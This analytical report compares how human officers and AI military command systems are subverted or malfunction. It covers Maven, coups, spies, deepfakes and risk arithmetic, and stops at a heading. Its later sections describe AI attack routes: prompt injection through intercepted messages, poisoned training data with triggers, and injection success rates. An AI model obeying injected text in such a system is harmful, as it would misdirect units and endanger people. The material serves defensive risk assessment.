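# Subversion and malfunction in AI military command compared with human command chains

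## What a command chain does, what AI now does in it, and what to compare

A command chain is the series of commanders who pass orders from the top of an armed force to those who carry them out. Each position in the chain, called a node, receives orders and either issues further orders or carries them out. People have traditionally filled every node. Over the past decade, armed forces have used software alongside them, first to sort intelligence, later to propose targets and plans, and in some trials to direct drones. An AI command system is software that turns a commander's goal into orders for other units, with or without a human approving each order.

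A node can fail through subversion or malfunction. Subversion means that someone without the right to command makes the node serve their purposes by deceiving, recruiting, coercing, hacking or tampering with it, as when an officer takes a bribe or a program obeys a hacker. Malfunction means that the node gives wrong orders or none without having been subverted, as when an officer collapses from exhaustion or a program crashes. Human and AI commanders can both fail in either way, so the comparison should cover how often each fails, how long the failures last and how widely their effects spread.

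### From one goal to a thousand orders

Suppose a force has 1 top commander, 10 group commanders, 100 team commanders and 1,000 crews or drones, so that every commander has ten direct subordinates. These numbers are illustrative. The top commander wants to keep an enemy from crossing a river for three days. No drone crew can act on that goal directly, so the top commander divides the river into ten sectors and gives each group commander one sector, 100 crews and the three-day limit. The northern group commander, who knows that the sector has one bridge and two fords, sends four teams to the bridge and two to each ford, and keeps two in reserve. A team commander at the bridge tells one crew to watch the eastern road until midnight and another to stand ready to strike whatever comes down it. By the time every crew has its instructions, the original goal has become 1,110 orders, and the group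 and team commanders have added details that the commanders above them did not know.

Armies deliberately leave subordinates some room to decide how to carry out orders, a practice now called mission command. The US Army's manual on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), traces it to the Prussian army of the nineteenth century, whose commanders gave a subordinate a clear goal, the resources to reach it and a time frame, and left the method open. The reasoning is that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in combat, or could keep up with them all, and the subordinate on the spot often sees more. The Prussians expected leaders to adapt to what they saw even when that meant violating earlier instructions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of modern forces, from those where one or a few people hold the right to decide to those that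 spread it widely, with most real ones in between.

Reports travel up the chain. A group commander who hears that the eastern road is empty can move the bridge teams to the fords. This works only if subordinates are willing to report bad news. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) stresses this condition because a commander who discourages bad news ends up working from false assumptions.

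Inside each headquarters, the commander decides and answers for the result. Under the Australian manual, only an individual can hold the authority to command, and a commander who delegates a task stays accountable for it. The staff does most of the other work. It gathers and checks information, recommends courses of action, turns the commander's decision into plans and orders, and follows what happens next. Trusted staff officers also settle routine matters in the commander's name. According to the manual, a competent commander could do much of this alone, but "very slowly". The deputy's role is to take over command when needed. In a US battalion or brigade, the deputy is the executive officer, who is second in the line of command and until then supervises the staff, according to the US Army's *Responsibilities and Duties of Battalion Brigade and Division Staff Officers* (2005).

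AI software has so far taken over staff work much more than command. The best public measure comes from exercises that the US 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. With AI tools, about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Exercises are easier than war, so the ratio probably overstates how well the software would perform in combat. The staff was smaller, but the same officers held the right to decide.

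### Advising, drafting and directing

An AI system that advises gives a commander information or recommendations. Some advisory systems, as Hepworth and colleagues point out, only merge data from many sensors into one picture. Others rank targets or courses of action. An AI system that drafts produces an order ready to send, which a human approves or rejects. An AI system that directs sends orders to other units itself, within limits that a human set beforehand.

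Whether an AI system advises, drafts orders or directs units determines which human checks an attacker or a software fault has to get past. False advice does harm only if a commander believes it, and a false draft only if someone approves it. When the system directs units itself, a false order goes straight to them.

In practice, drafting can become hard to distinguish from directing. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, describes how decision tools narrow the options a commander considers, and cites reports from Gaza that some approvals of AI-suggested targets took as little as 20 seconds. If those reports are right, the approver had time to confirm one or two facts but not to judge whether the target made sense. When estimating risk, a drafting system whose approver has so little time should be grouped with the systems that direct.

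AI command raises somewhat different issues from those in the debate about autonomous weapons. The US definition, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, covers a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone of this kind is at the bottom of the command chain and can misdirect only itself, whereas a command system may misdirect hundreds of units without firing anything itself.

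### What is in use in late 2026

The largest case is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS, computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone imagery. A user picks one, the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, and the user orders the strike from the same screen. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users ask about the data in plain language. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reported in May 2026 that Maven can also summarize intelligence reports and draft possible courses of action.

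The United States used Maven heavily in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the Pentagon chief AI officer's testimony to Congress, puts the total at more than 13,000. The size of the change depends on the baseline. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) compares it with the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq and says the tempo "more than doubled".

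Accounts also differ on how much of the targeting the software did. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's language model Claude inside Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* relays a *Washington Post* report of hundreds of suggested targets, with coordinates and a ranking. Officials have been consistent about the human role. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that people always make the final decision to engage, as Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reported. If that is accurate, Maven is a system that advises and partly drafts. At a Washington hearing in September, critics questioned how much checking the final decision involves at 1,000 targets a day, as Oliverio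 (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Maven has since grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Stanley's testimony describes one shared view of the war for everyone from the forward operator to the president. This makes coordination easier, but it also means that many levels of the chain now depend on the same software.

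They also depended for a time on the same language model. CSIS quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, conceding that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", Anthropic. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May, after a dispute with the company over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Having more vendors should make it less likely that one bad model affects everyone, but it does not address a fault in the platform the models run on.

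The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. Its agents, which are software that carries out a series of tasks by itself on a user's behalf, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, so its stated role is advisory. It is hard for outsiders to tell how well it works. Kane and Chaudhry note that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations across its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network, and made no statement about their status.

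By May the Pentagon's general AI platform had deployed more than 60,000 agents, according to Stanley. Most of them look up rules or handle paperwork, and few are anywhere near a command chain. In *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), a defence intelligence security official told Washington Technology that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. If the Pentagon cannot keep track of its clerical agents, it has work to do before it lets agents direct military units.

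The clearest move towards AI that directs is in drones. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes the US Air Force's Loyal Wingman concept, in which one operator commands several autonomous aircraft that share data and adapt to threats as a group. A pilot in a crewed jet could set the group's task while software divides it among the drones. These aircraft are not yet in service. In June 2026, Defense One reported the contracts to build them in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*. Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme for semi-autonomous swarms, was in testing when Stanley testified in May. By October the Pentagon's plans included a command for autonomous warfare, AUTOWARCOM, which Tucker (2026) discusses in *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*.

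Russia's Svod has a more modest, advisory role. Project Ploughshares describes the reported roll-out of the system, which merges drone, sensor and battlefield reports into one picture for commanders and forward units. According to the analysts it cites, Russia introduced Svod partly because its officers were failing to decide in time during individual engagements. The comparison therefore has to include the failures of human officers as well as those of AI.

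The Chinese work that the Belfer Center describes is in simulation. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations autonomously, as a testing ground for future confrontations. Building a war game is easier for a model than commanding a side in it, and both are very different from commanding troops, since a simulation includes disruptions such as radio jamming only if its designers thought of them.

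Researchers disagree about whether AI should go further and hold nodes of its own. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues for treating agents as subordinates that are organised under human commanders and qualified on real missions, while humans own the risk. His evidence is a hobby project in which a few dozen agents search for underpriced computer hardware. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, want AI to assist commanders without displacing their judgement. They warn that a system that does something nobody programmed or anticipated can exceed its commander's intent, which they call "insubordination by algorithm".

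The worry that a machine will act unexpectedly is fair, but it applies to people as well. Mission command asks officers to do things their superiors did not anticipate, and the Prussian version let them break instructions to do so. An objection to a machine should therefore rest on how often its unexpected actions are bad, how soon someone stops them and how many units they affect in the meantime, rather than on surprise alone.

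### Three quantities and a first calculation

These can be estimated, at least roughly, for people and machines alike. One is how often a node fails, counting subversion and malfunction together. Another is how long it takes until removal, when someone takes authority away from the failed node. The last is reach, the share of the force that the failed node can misdirect. In the example force a group commander has a reach of a tenth, or 100 crews. Multiplying gives a rough measure of harm:

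*misdirected unit-hours a year = number of nodes × failures per node a year × hours until removal × reach in units*

One unit-hour is one crew or drone under wrong orders for one hour.

If each of the ten human group commanders fails 0.02 times a year, or once in fifty years of service, and stays in command for 10 hours afterwards, the result is 10 × 0.02 × 10 × 100 = 200 unit-hours a year.

If copies of one AI command system replace all ten, a single fault can misdirect all ten groups at once, because the copies share their flaws. This is a shared failure, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose it happens 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years, with a reach of 1,000. If someone catches it in ten minutes (1/6 hours), the result is 0.005 × 1/6 × 1,000, or about 0.8 unit-hours a year. If it goes unnoticed for 100 hours, the result is 500 unit-hours a year.

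| Illustrative case | Failures a year, all groups | Hours until removal | Reach | Unit-hours a year | Unit-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten human group commanders | 0.2 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Shared AI fault, caught in ten minutes | 0.005 | 1/6 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 167 |
| Shared AI fault, caught in 40 hours | 0.005 | 40 | 1,000 | 200 | 40,000 |
| Shared AI fault, unnoticed for 100 hours | 0.005 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 100,000 |

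With these inputs, the comparison depends mostly on how long an AI fault lasts before it is removed. The two chains do equally well if the fault lasts 40 hours, and the AI chain does better if it is shorter. If the fault lasts ten minutes, it would have to occur 1.2 times a year, 240 times as often as assumed, before the two chains did equally well.

A comparison can also go wrong here by assuming, without evidence, that machine faults stay hidden longer than human ones. The machine's total of 500 unit-hours assumes that nobody checks it for four days, while the officers are removed within half a day. If the officers also had 100 hours, their total would rise to 2,000, four times the machine's. On these numbers, the AI chain is worse only if its faults stay hidden more than four times as long as human ones. Whether they do is a question for evidence, and the answer may differ between a crash,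 which everyone sees, and a covert hijacking.

This calculation covers only the group level. If commanders at other levels failed at the same rate and for as long, the top commander would add another 200 unit-hours a year and the 100 team commanders 200 more, because the number of commanders times the number of units under each is 1,000 at every level. Automating the group level would not remove those 400 unit-hours. The calculation for AI also leaves out failures of a single copy, which can happen when its radio link or computer breaks.

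### What the sum leaves out

The biggest omission from unit-hours is that misdirected force may do irreversible harm. An hour a crew spends watching the wrong road counts the same as an hour it spends shelling its own side, though no later order can undo the shelling. At the pace of the first day in Iran, 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten minutes is about seven strikes. At the 5,000 a day that Kane and Chaudhry cite from a recent book on Maven, it is about 35. So the case that scores 0.8, the best result in the table, could still include dozens of strikes on the wrong places. One example of irreversible harm is the strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 170 people on the campaign's first day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

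Averages also leave out how the harm is spread over time and across the force. The human total of 200 comes from one failure about every five years, each affecting a tenth of the force while the other nine groups keep working and can help contain it. The AI total of 500 comes from a single failure after two centuries without one, when every group obeys wrong orders for four days. If a country loses a war in those four days, the earlier years without failure don't help it. This is one reason critics object that automation concentrates control, even where AI does less harm on average.

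The failure rates above are guesses chosen to show the reasoning, and good estimates will take a long time to get. Officers have long service records, but these omit failures that nobody found. AI models change too fast to build up a record. The Pentagon's strategy calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate them has not kept pace.

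A yearly rate also suits malfunction better than subversion. Hardware breaks and people fall ill at times nobody chooses, but an enemy who has bribed an officer or planted a flaw in a program can wait, for months if necessary, and use it when the force matters most, such as on the night of a river crossing. A rate of 0.005 a year can therefore understate the danger from either a traitor or a hacked machine.

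## Judging how easily human officers can be turned or deceived

Every armed force depends on people whom an enemy can bribe, frighten, win over or fool. Some attacks act on an officer's motives, through bribes, blackmail, threats or appeals to factional loyalty. Others act on the officer's beliefs, such as a forged order that looks genuine. Persuasion can do either. Background checks are meant to find officers with bad motives, so they don't protect a loyal officer against a convincing forgery.

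The evidence is better for coups than for spying, because coups happen in public and spies show up in service records only after they are caught. Any rate of human subversion calculated from known cases is therefore a minimum.

### Money, blackmail and threats

Some traitors volunteer. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer with money troubles, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967 and offered to sell the keys to the navy's cipher machines. He later brought in a friend and relatives, and the group kept selling secrets until 1985, when the FBI arrested him after a tip from his former wife. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer, offered to spy for the Soviets in the early 1960s and rose to command the dockyard at Simon's Town, his country's main naval base, before his arrest in 1983.

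Moscow used both men to gather information rather than to give false orders, which would have risked exposing them. But Gerhardt held a command for years while working for Moscow, and his own navy kept promoting him.

Blackmail works only if the victim fears exposure more than he fears committing treason. John Vassall was a clerk in the British naval attaché's office in Moscow in the 1950s, when homosexuality was still a crime in Britain. Soviet agents photographed him with other men and used the pictures to blackmail him, and he passed them naval documents until his arrest in 1962. The threat would have been much weaker if homosexuality had been legal, so a force can reduce its vulnerability to blackmail by punishing fewer private matters.

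Direct coercion is harder to keep up. A captor can hold a commander at gunpoint, but the commander may cooperate only while the threat lasts, and colleagues tend to notice when a senior officer is missing.

### The Turkish coup attempt of July 2016

On 15 July 2016, a group of Turkish officers tried to take over their country's command chain. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, who denied any involvement. The plotters called themselves the Peace at Home Council, after a saying of Atatürk, the republic's secular founder. Whatever their real allegiance, they acted as a faction, a group of officers whose loyalty to each other or to a cause outweighs their loyalty to the chain.

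Some of the plotters worked in the General Staff, the headquarters at the top of the chain, so they did not have to break into the military's communications. They used the armed forces' own message system to send a martial-law directive, with a list of officers who were to take over as martial-law commanders. The message that units received really did come from headquarters, but its senders had no authority to issue it. Many conscripts said afterwards that their officers had told them they were going on an exercise.

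Officers from the general staff's own headquarters seized its chief, Hulusi Akar, and took him to an air base outside Ankara. By his account, they pressed him to sign their declaration and he refused. His signature would have given the directive the apparent consent of the lawful commander, which it lacked. By the morning of 16 July the government had named Ümit Dündar, the commander of the First Army in Istanbul, as acting chief, so loyal units again had a chief to obey. Akar was free later that morning.

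Most units stayed out of Turkey's coup attempt. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Military says 8,651 soldiers participated in Turkey's coup attempt*, the General Staff counted 8,651 participants, or 1.5% of the armed forces. Bianet, citing the military's website, put the total size of the forces at 570,111. The participants included 1,676 privates and 1,214 military students, many of whom probably just went where their officers sent them. Without these two groups, the share is about 1%. The count is probably low, because the General Staff had an interest in showing that the army as a whole was loyal and published the figure within two weeks.

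Several things held the other units back, and it is hard to say how much each mattered. The plot leaked before it began. In the official Turkish account, an army pilot went to the intelligence agency on the afternoon of 15 July, and Akar then ordered military aircraft to stay on the ground and armoured vehicles to stay in barracks. The plotters had planned to move at three in the morning but began that evening instead, while the country was awake. Senior commanders, including Dündar, denounced the coup on television, and President Erdoğan called people into the streets by video call. An officer holding the directive could see that his superiors disagreed, and waiting was the safest choice for anyone unsure who would win. Some units must have stayed in barracks out of caution rather than loyalty, and they might have joined the coup if the plotters had looked stronger.

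Personal ties also mattered. Brigadier General Semih Terzi flew to Ankara to take over the special forces headquarters. The special forces commander, Zekai Aksakallı, was elsewhere, but he called a sergeant he knew there, Ömer Halisdemir, and ordered him to stop Terzi. Halisdemir shot Terzi, and Terzi's men killed Halisdemir. Terzi outranked Halisdemir, but the takeover failed because Aksakallı and Halisdemir trusted each other and could speak directly.

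The small share of participants is only partly reassuring. They used 24 fighter jets, 37 helicopters and 74 tanks, by the General Staff's count, and about 250 people died, not counting the plotters. Participation also seems to have been far higher among senior officers than in the ranks. *Turkey Formally Charges 99 Generals, Admirals For Coup Attempt* (2016) reports that about a third of the country's senior officers were charged within five days. A charge is not proof, and many generals hold staff jobs with few troops under them. Still, if anything like a third of the generals were involved, they brought a much smaller share of the force with them than their rank would suggest, so winning over a general did not automatically win over the people below.

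The government then had to decide whom it could still trust. By March 2017 it had dismissed 22,920 military personnel (6,511 officers and 16,409 cadets), according to Turkish Minute's *Turkish Government Dismissed 22,920 Military Personnel After July 15* (2017). That is more than two and a half times the number said to have taken part. The faction may have been much larger than the group that acted, the government may have dismissed thousands of people who had done nothing, or both. No test shows whether an officer is loyal, so a force that discovers a faction will probably keep some of the faction's members and dismiss some innocent people.

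### The forged surrender of March 2022

The attack on Ukraine's chain of command in March 2022 came from outside and could work only if people believed a false message. On 16 March, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24 and put a message falsely attributed to President Zelensky into its news ticker, telling Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons. A deepfake, a video forged with AI, carried much the same message. The file's metadata dated it to two hours before it appeared on a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022). Nobody has established who made the video.

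There is no sign that any unit obeyed. The face in the video did not match the body and the voice was wrong, according to Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022). Ukrainians had also been expecting it. On 2 March a government communications centre had warned of a fake surrender video meant to make the troops retreat, in a post that IFLScience quotes. Soldiers passed on similar warnings on Telegram the same day, according to CyberScoop's *Zelenskyy deepfake crude, but still might be a harbinger of dangers ahead* (2022). Zelensky was also free to answer, and he posted his own video within minutes of the station's announcement that it had been hacked.

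Showing the fake surrender order on television probably also made it less convincing, because a real one would reach a brigade through its headquarters, and an officer could call there to check. An attacker inside the command chain who could also fake the commander's image and voice would be much more dangerous than these forgers, who were outside the chain, or the plotters in Turkey, who were inside it but could not get the chief to speak for them. The danger would be greater still if the attacker held the real commander prisoner and so kept him from denying the order.

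Defenders can no longer count on one of these protections, the poor quality of the forgery. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, stressed to Fortune (2022) how unconvincing the video was, but the tools for forging faces and voices have improved a great deal since. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology, told Wired that a more professional video, released early in a more successful advance on Kyiv, could have caused a lot of confusion.

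Warning people about fakes can itself do harm. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness told CyberScoop that once people know about forgeries, anyone can dismiss a genuine recording as one. In a command chain, officers may therefore doubt a real order to cease fire or withdraw, and units may lose time, or lives, while they check it.

### Vetting and nuclear reliability programmes

Vetting is meant to keep out people with bad motives or obvious weak points. Investigators check criminal, financial and employment records and interview the candidate. The best figures on how vetting works over time come from the US Personnel Reliability Program, which adds continuous monitoring for people who handle nuclear weapons. The program covers enlisted technicians and guards as well as officers, so it is only a rough guide to commanders. Armed forces publish nothing comparable for ordinary commanders.

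A certifying official screens the medical and personnel files of each candidate for nuclear duty and interviews the candidate. Supervisors, medical staff and colleagues are then supposed to report anything worrying. According to ClearanceJobs (2025), when an official decides that someone no longer meets the standard, that person comes off nuclear duty during a review by a more senior official and receives the reasons in writing within 15 days.

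The programme covered 119,625 people in 1975 and removed 5,128 of them, or 4.3%, according to Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*. By 1990 it covered 66,510 and removed 1,900, or 2.9%. The yearly share peaked at 5.0% in 1978. Abrams attributes most of the later fall to drug testing and the "zero tolerance" policy that the military adopted in 1981. Over the sixteen years, officials removed about 66,000 people for these reasons:

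| Reason for removal, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Unreliable mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 11% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

The table does not include a count of people whom an enemy had turned. Drink, drugs and resentment may make a person easier to recruit, so removing people with these problems probably reduces the risk of subversion somewhat, but a spy who showed none of them would pass. The 3 or 4% is therefore neither the yearly rate at which officers become traitors nor evidence that the programme catches most of them.

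The figures don't support Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. That number depends on how long each person stayed before removal. If the average was three months, 1,900 removals a year would mean about 475 such people at any moment, and if it was two years, 3,800. Unstable people who were never caught would add to either total.

Colleagues are well placed to notice early warning signs, but they often don't report them. Between January 1989 and January 1990, four men connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State killed themselves or other people. All four had at some point been certified under the US military's nuclear personnel reliability programme. One had talked of suicide to fellow servicemen, who thought he was joking. Colleagues knew that another carried an unauthorised handgun, drank heavily and said he would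 have no problem killing anyone. None of this reached the programme's supervisors, according to *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. A Pentagon official told the auditors that reports from peers rarely alerted supervisors to potential problems. These cases involved personal breakdowns rather than subversion, but colleagues would also have to notice and report an officer who had started working for someone else.

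The auditors also found gaps in the repeat checks. In 1992 the army reinvestigated people in the most sensitive nuclear posts every five years, the air force did so only for its military personnel, and the navy had no such requirement. A draft directive was to extend the five-year rule to everyone in the programme, though a spy could still work undisturbed for years between checks.

Monitoring at this level is practical for a small group. The air force programme covered 12,000 people in 2012 and took nearly 38,000 hours of administrative work on its bases, or about three hours per person, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* records that the burden was still unpopular enough that the services later made changes to reduce it. Abrams quotes a description of the programme as a peacetime one whose procedures may be impractical in war. This is a bigger limitation,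 because the checks may be weakest when an enemy has most to gain from a turned officer.

### Authenticating orders and knowing the sender

Authentication lets the person who receives an order check where it came from. In its simplest form, the operators at both ends of a radio link hold the same secret table for the day. The recipient reads out two letters, and the sender has to answer with the letter the table gives for that pair. A forger without the table has a one in 26 chance of guessing correctly on each try. Nuclear crews use sealed authenticators, which are packets containing a code that must match the one in the order. Encrypted networks make a similar check automatically, using keys instead of tables.

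An authentication table or key shows that the sender had the secret, but not that he is loyal or acting freely. The Turkish directive would have passed any such test, since it came from the right headquarters over the right system, and Walker's customers had the keys themselves. Authentication therefore works well against an outsider with a forged video but poorly against an insider or a thief, which is why nuclear forces add a two-person rule and officers learn to refuse plainly unlawful orders.

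Personal acquaintance partly fills that gap. An officer who has worked with a commander for years knows how that commander talks, what he would never ask for and which number to call back on. AI voice cloning makes the commander's way of talking a less reliable check, but the officer can still verify an order by calling back on a known number or asking about something they once did together. Command chains have less of this protection when officers change posts every few months or know their superiors only through a screen.

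Personal acquaintance can also help an attacker. Walker recruited a friend and his own relatives, and factions grow among people who trained together. The men at Bangor who kept quiet about a colleague probably did so partly because they knew him.

### What AI persuasion adds

AI systems can now also try to persuade an officer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, provides the strongest evidence so far that AI is more persuasive than skilled people. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a neutral chat, elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points.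 The AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though they had picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, each participant could keep a £1 bonus or give any part of it to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

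When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and in the charity experiment there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

These results are weak evidence that a chatbot could turn a colonel. The participants were volunteers talking to strangers, and they lost at most a pound by changing their minds. An officer who betrays the chain of command risks prison or death, and the contempt of everyone he works with. Officers also have training, rules about outside contacts, and colleagues who can tell them that a claim is false. No one in these experiments tried to get someone to break an oath or disobey an order.

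The results are more relevant to smaller requests. An attacker may only need to convince a tired staff officer that a road is clear, or to send a file to someone who seems to be a colleague. False claims were persuasive in the experiments, and a brief effect is enough if the officer acts within the hour. But the AI's advantage depended on long messages and a willing reader, and operational messages are short. A force can limit the danger by keeping long conversations with unverified contacts off the systems its officers use for orders.

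AI also reduces the labor needed to approach officers. A human recruiter can work on only a few targets at a time, while software can hold thousands of conversations at once, in any language. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a shortage of human workers limits scams and influence campaigns, and that AI could remove this limit. Recruiters could then approach more officers, even if each attempt remains very unlikely to succeed.

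### What an assessor should record

An enemy has to win over each officer separately, and the fact that a bribe works on one is little evidence that it will work on the next. If, for illustration, each of ten group commanders independently had a 1% chance of being turned, the chance of an enemy turning at least three of them would be about one in 8,800.

A faction can undo this protection. Suppose instead that nobody takes bribes, but there is a one-in-fifty chance that the force contains a faction, and if it does, each commander has a one-in-three chance of belonging to it. The average commander is now less likely to be disloyal, at about 0.7%, but the chance that at least three are disloyal together rises to about one in 71. This is the human version of a shared failure, and the charges against a third of Turkey's generals suggest that it happens. An assessor should therefore ask not only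 how honest each officer is, but also how the officers came to know each other and whether they owe their posts to the same patron, school or movement.

The risk that a plot will leak grows with every person approached. If each has a 5% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody does is 60% after ten approaches, 8% after fifty and under 1% after a hundred. Software that contacted a thousand officers would almost certainly be exposed. One report can defeat a coup, because the plotters know each other and have to act together. It does much less against spies recruited separately, because the officer who reports an approach doesn't know who else agreed. The useful figure for an assessor is the share of test approaches that officers report. The silence at Bangor suggests that this share may be lower than commanders assume.

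A turned officer may also go unnoticed for years. Gerhardt lasted about twenty, so the ten hours before removal in the illustrative calculation for human commanders would be far too short for someone like him. But counting every hour in post would exaggerate the harm just as badly, because a spy who gives correct orders on all but one night misdirects units only on that night. An assessor needs to know both how long the enemy has access to the officer and how long the force obeys the officer's false orders. In Turkey, the plotters acted openly for less than a day, and it is still disputed how long they had been in place before that.

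## Judging how easily an AI command system can be hijacked

An AI command system has no debts or secrets, so an enemy cannot bribe or blackmail it, but the people who build and run it can still be bribed or blackmailed. Attackers can also falsify the system's inputs, tamper with its training, take over an account it obeys, or corrupt its supplier's updates.

To hijack an AI command system, an attacker has to find a flaw and then use it to issue orders that units carry out. The second step is hardest when the system only advises and easiest when it directs units itself.

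| Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | Nodes that one success can affect | How the force might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived sensors | A place within view or radio range of the sensors | All that rely on those sensors | Other sensors, or people on the spot, disagree |
| Prompt injection | A way to get text into material the system reads | All whose software reads that material | Logs show actions that nobody requested |
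| Data poisoning | A way to get documents into the training data | Every copy of the model, once the trigger reaches it | Screening of the data; otherwise little until the trigger appears |
| Stolen credentials | The login of a user or administrator | All that the account can reach | Access logs show unusual activity |
| Supplier's updates | Control of the supplier, or a foothold inside it | All that install the update | Tests before installation |

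### Deceived sensors

An attacker can mislead an AI command system without breaking into it, by setting up a decoy or transmitting a false signal for its sensors to pick up. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) lists false sensor data among the ways to make targeting software misidentify a target. Human commanders can be deceived in the same way. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment and fake radio traffic to persuade German commanders that the main attack would come at Calais.

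Two officers may disagree about a decoy, but two copies of one vision model will usually make the same mistake. Software can, however, compare a suspicious tank with heat readings, radar and last week's images faster than a staff could. This check helps only if the sources are independent. Maven's users share one picture of the battlefield, so if a false report enters it, ten commanders may think they are confirming the report when they are all looking at the same one.

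### Prompt injection

A language model receives its operator's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but models still sometimes confuse them. An officer who reads "withdraw at once" in a captured letter knows that the letter was not addressed to him, but a model may treat those words as an instruction.

The attacker only needs to write something that the system will read, which is easy in intelligence work. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a typical use in which the software combines intercepted enemy messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts. The enemy writes the intercepted messages and can imitate the posts.

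In November 2025, Anthropic published results from a benchmark of especially strong prompt injections, which the security company Gray Swan had built and run. It measured how often at least one attack succeeded within a given number of attempts:

| Model (late 2025) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
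| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Developers have since replaced all three models, so these rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The effect of repetition is probably more lasting. Claude, the best of the three, resisted about 95% of single attempts, but at least one of a hundred attempts succeeded 63% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, that figure would have been 99%. Evidently the attacks succeeded quickly on some tasks and failed every time on others. An armed force should therefore find out which of its own tasks are weak, since an average hides this.

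An enemy outside a classified network may get only a few attempts and may never learn whether they worked. But he can practise on a commercial model from the same family as the military one, because attacks that work on one model often work on related ones. If he uses a private copy, his failed attempts won't expose him. A recruiter has no copy of an officer to practise on, and he would probably be reported if he approached a hundred officers. The defending force can also run the same attacks on its own system every night and, when one succeeds, correct every copy, which it cannot do with its officers.

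To notice an injection, the force needs a record of what the system read and what it did afterward. If the software moves a team away from the bridge, and no officer's request or genuine report explains the move, a reviewer can use the record to find the document that caused it. Designers can also prevent the software that reads enemy material from sending orders. An injected instruction can still corrupt a summary, but a person or another system has to act on it.

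### The intrusion campaign disclosed in November 2025

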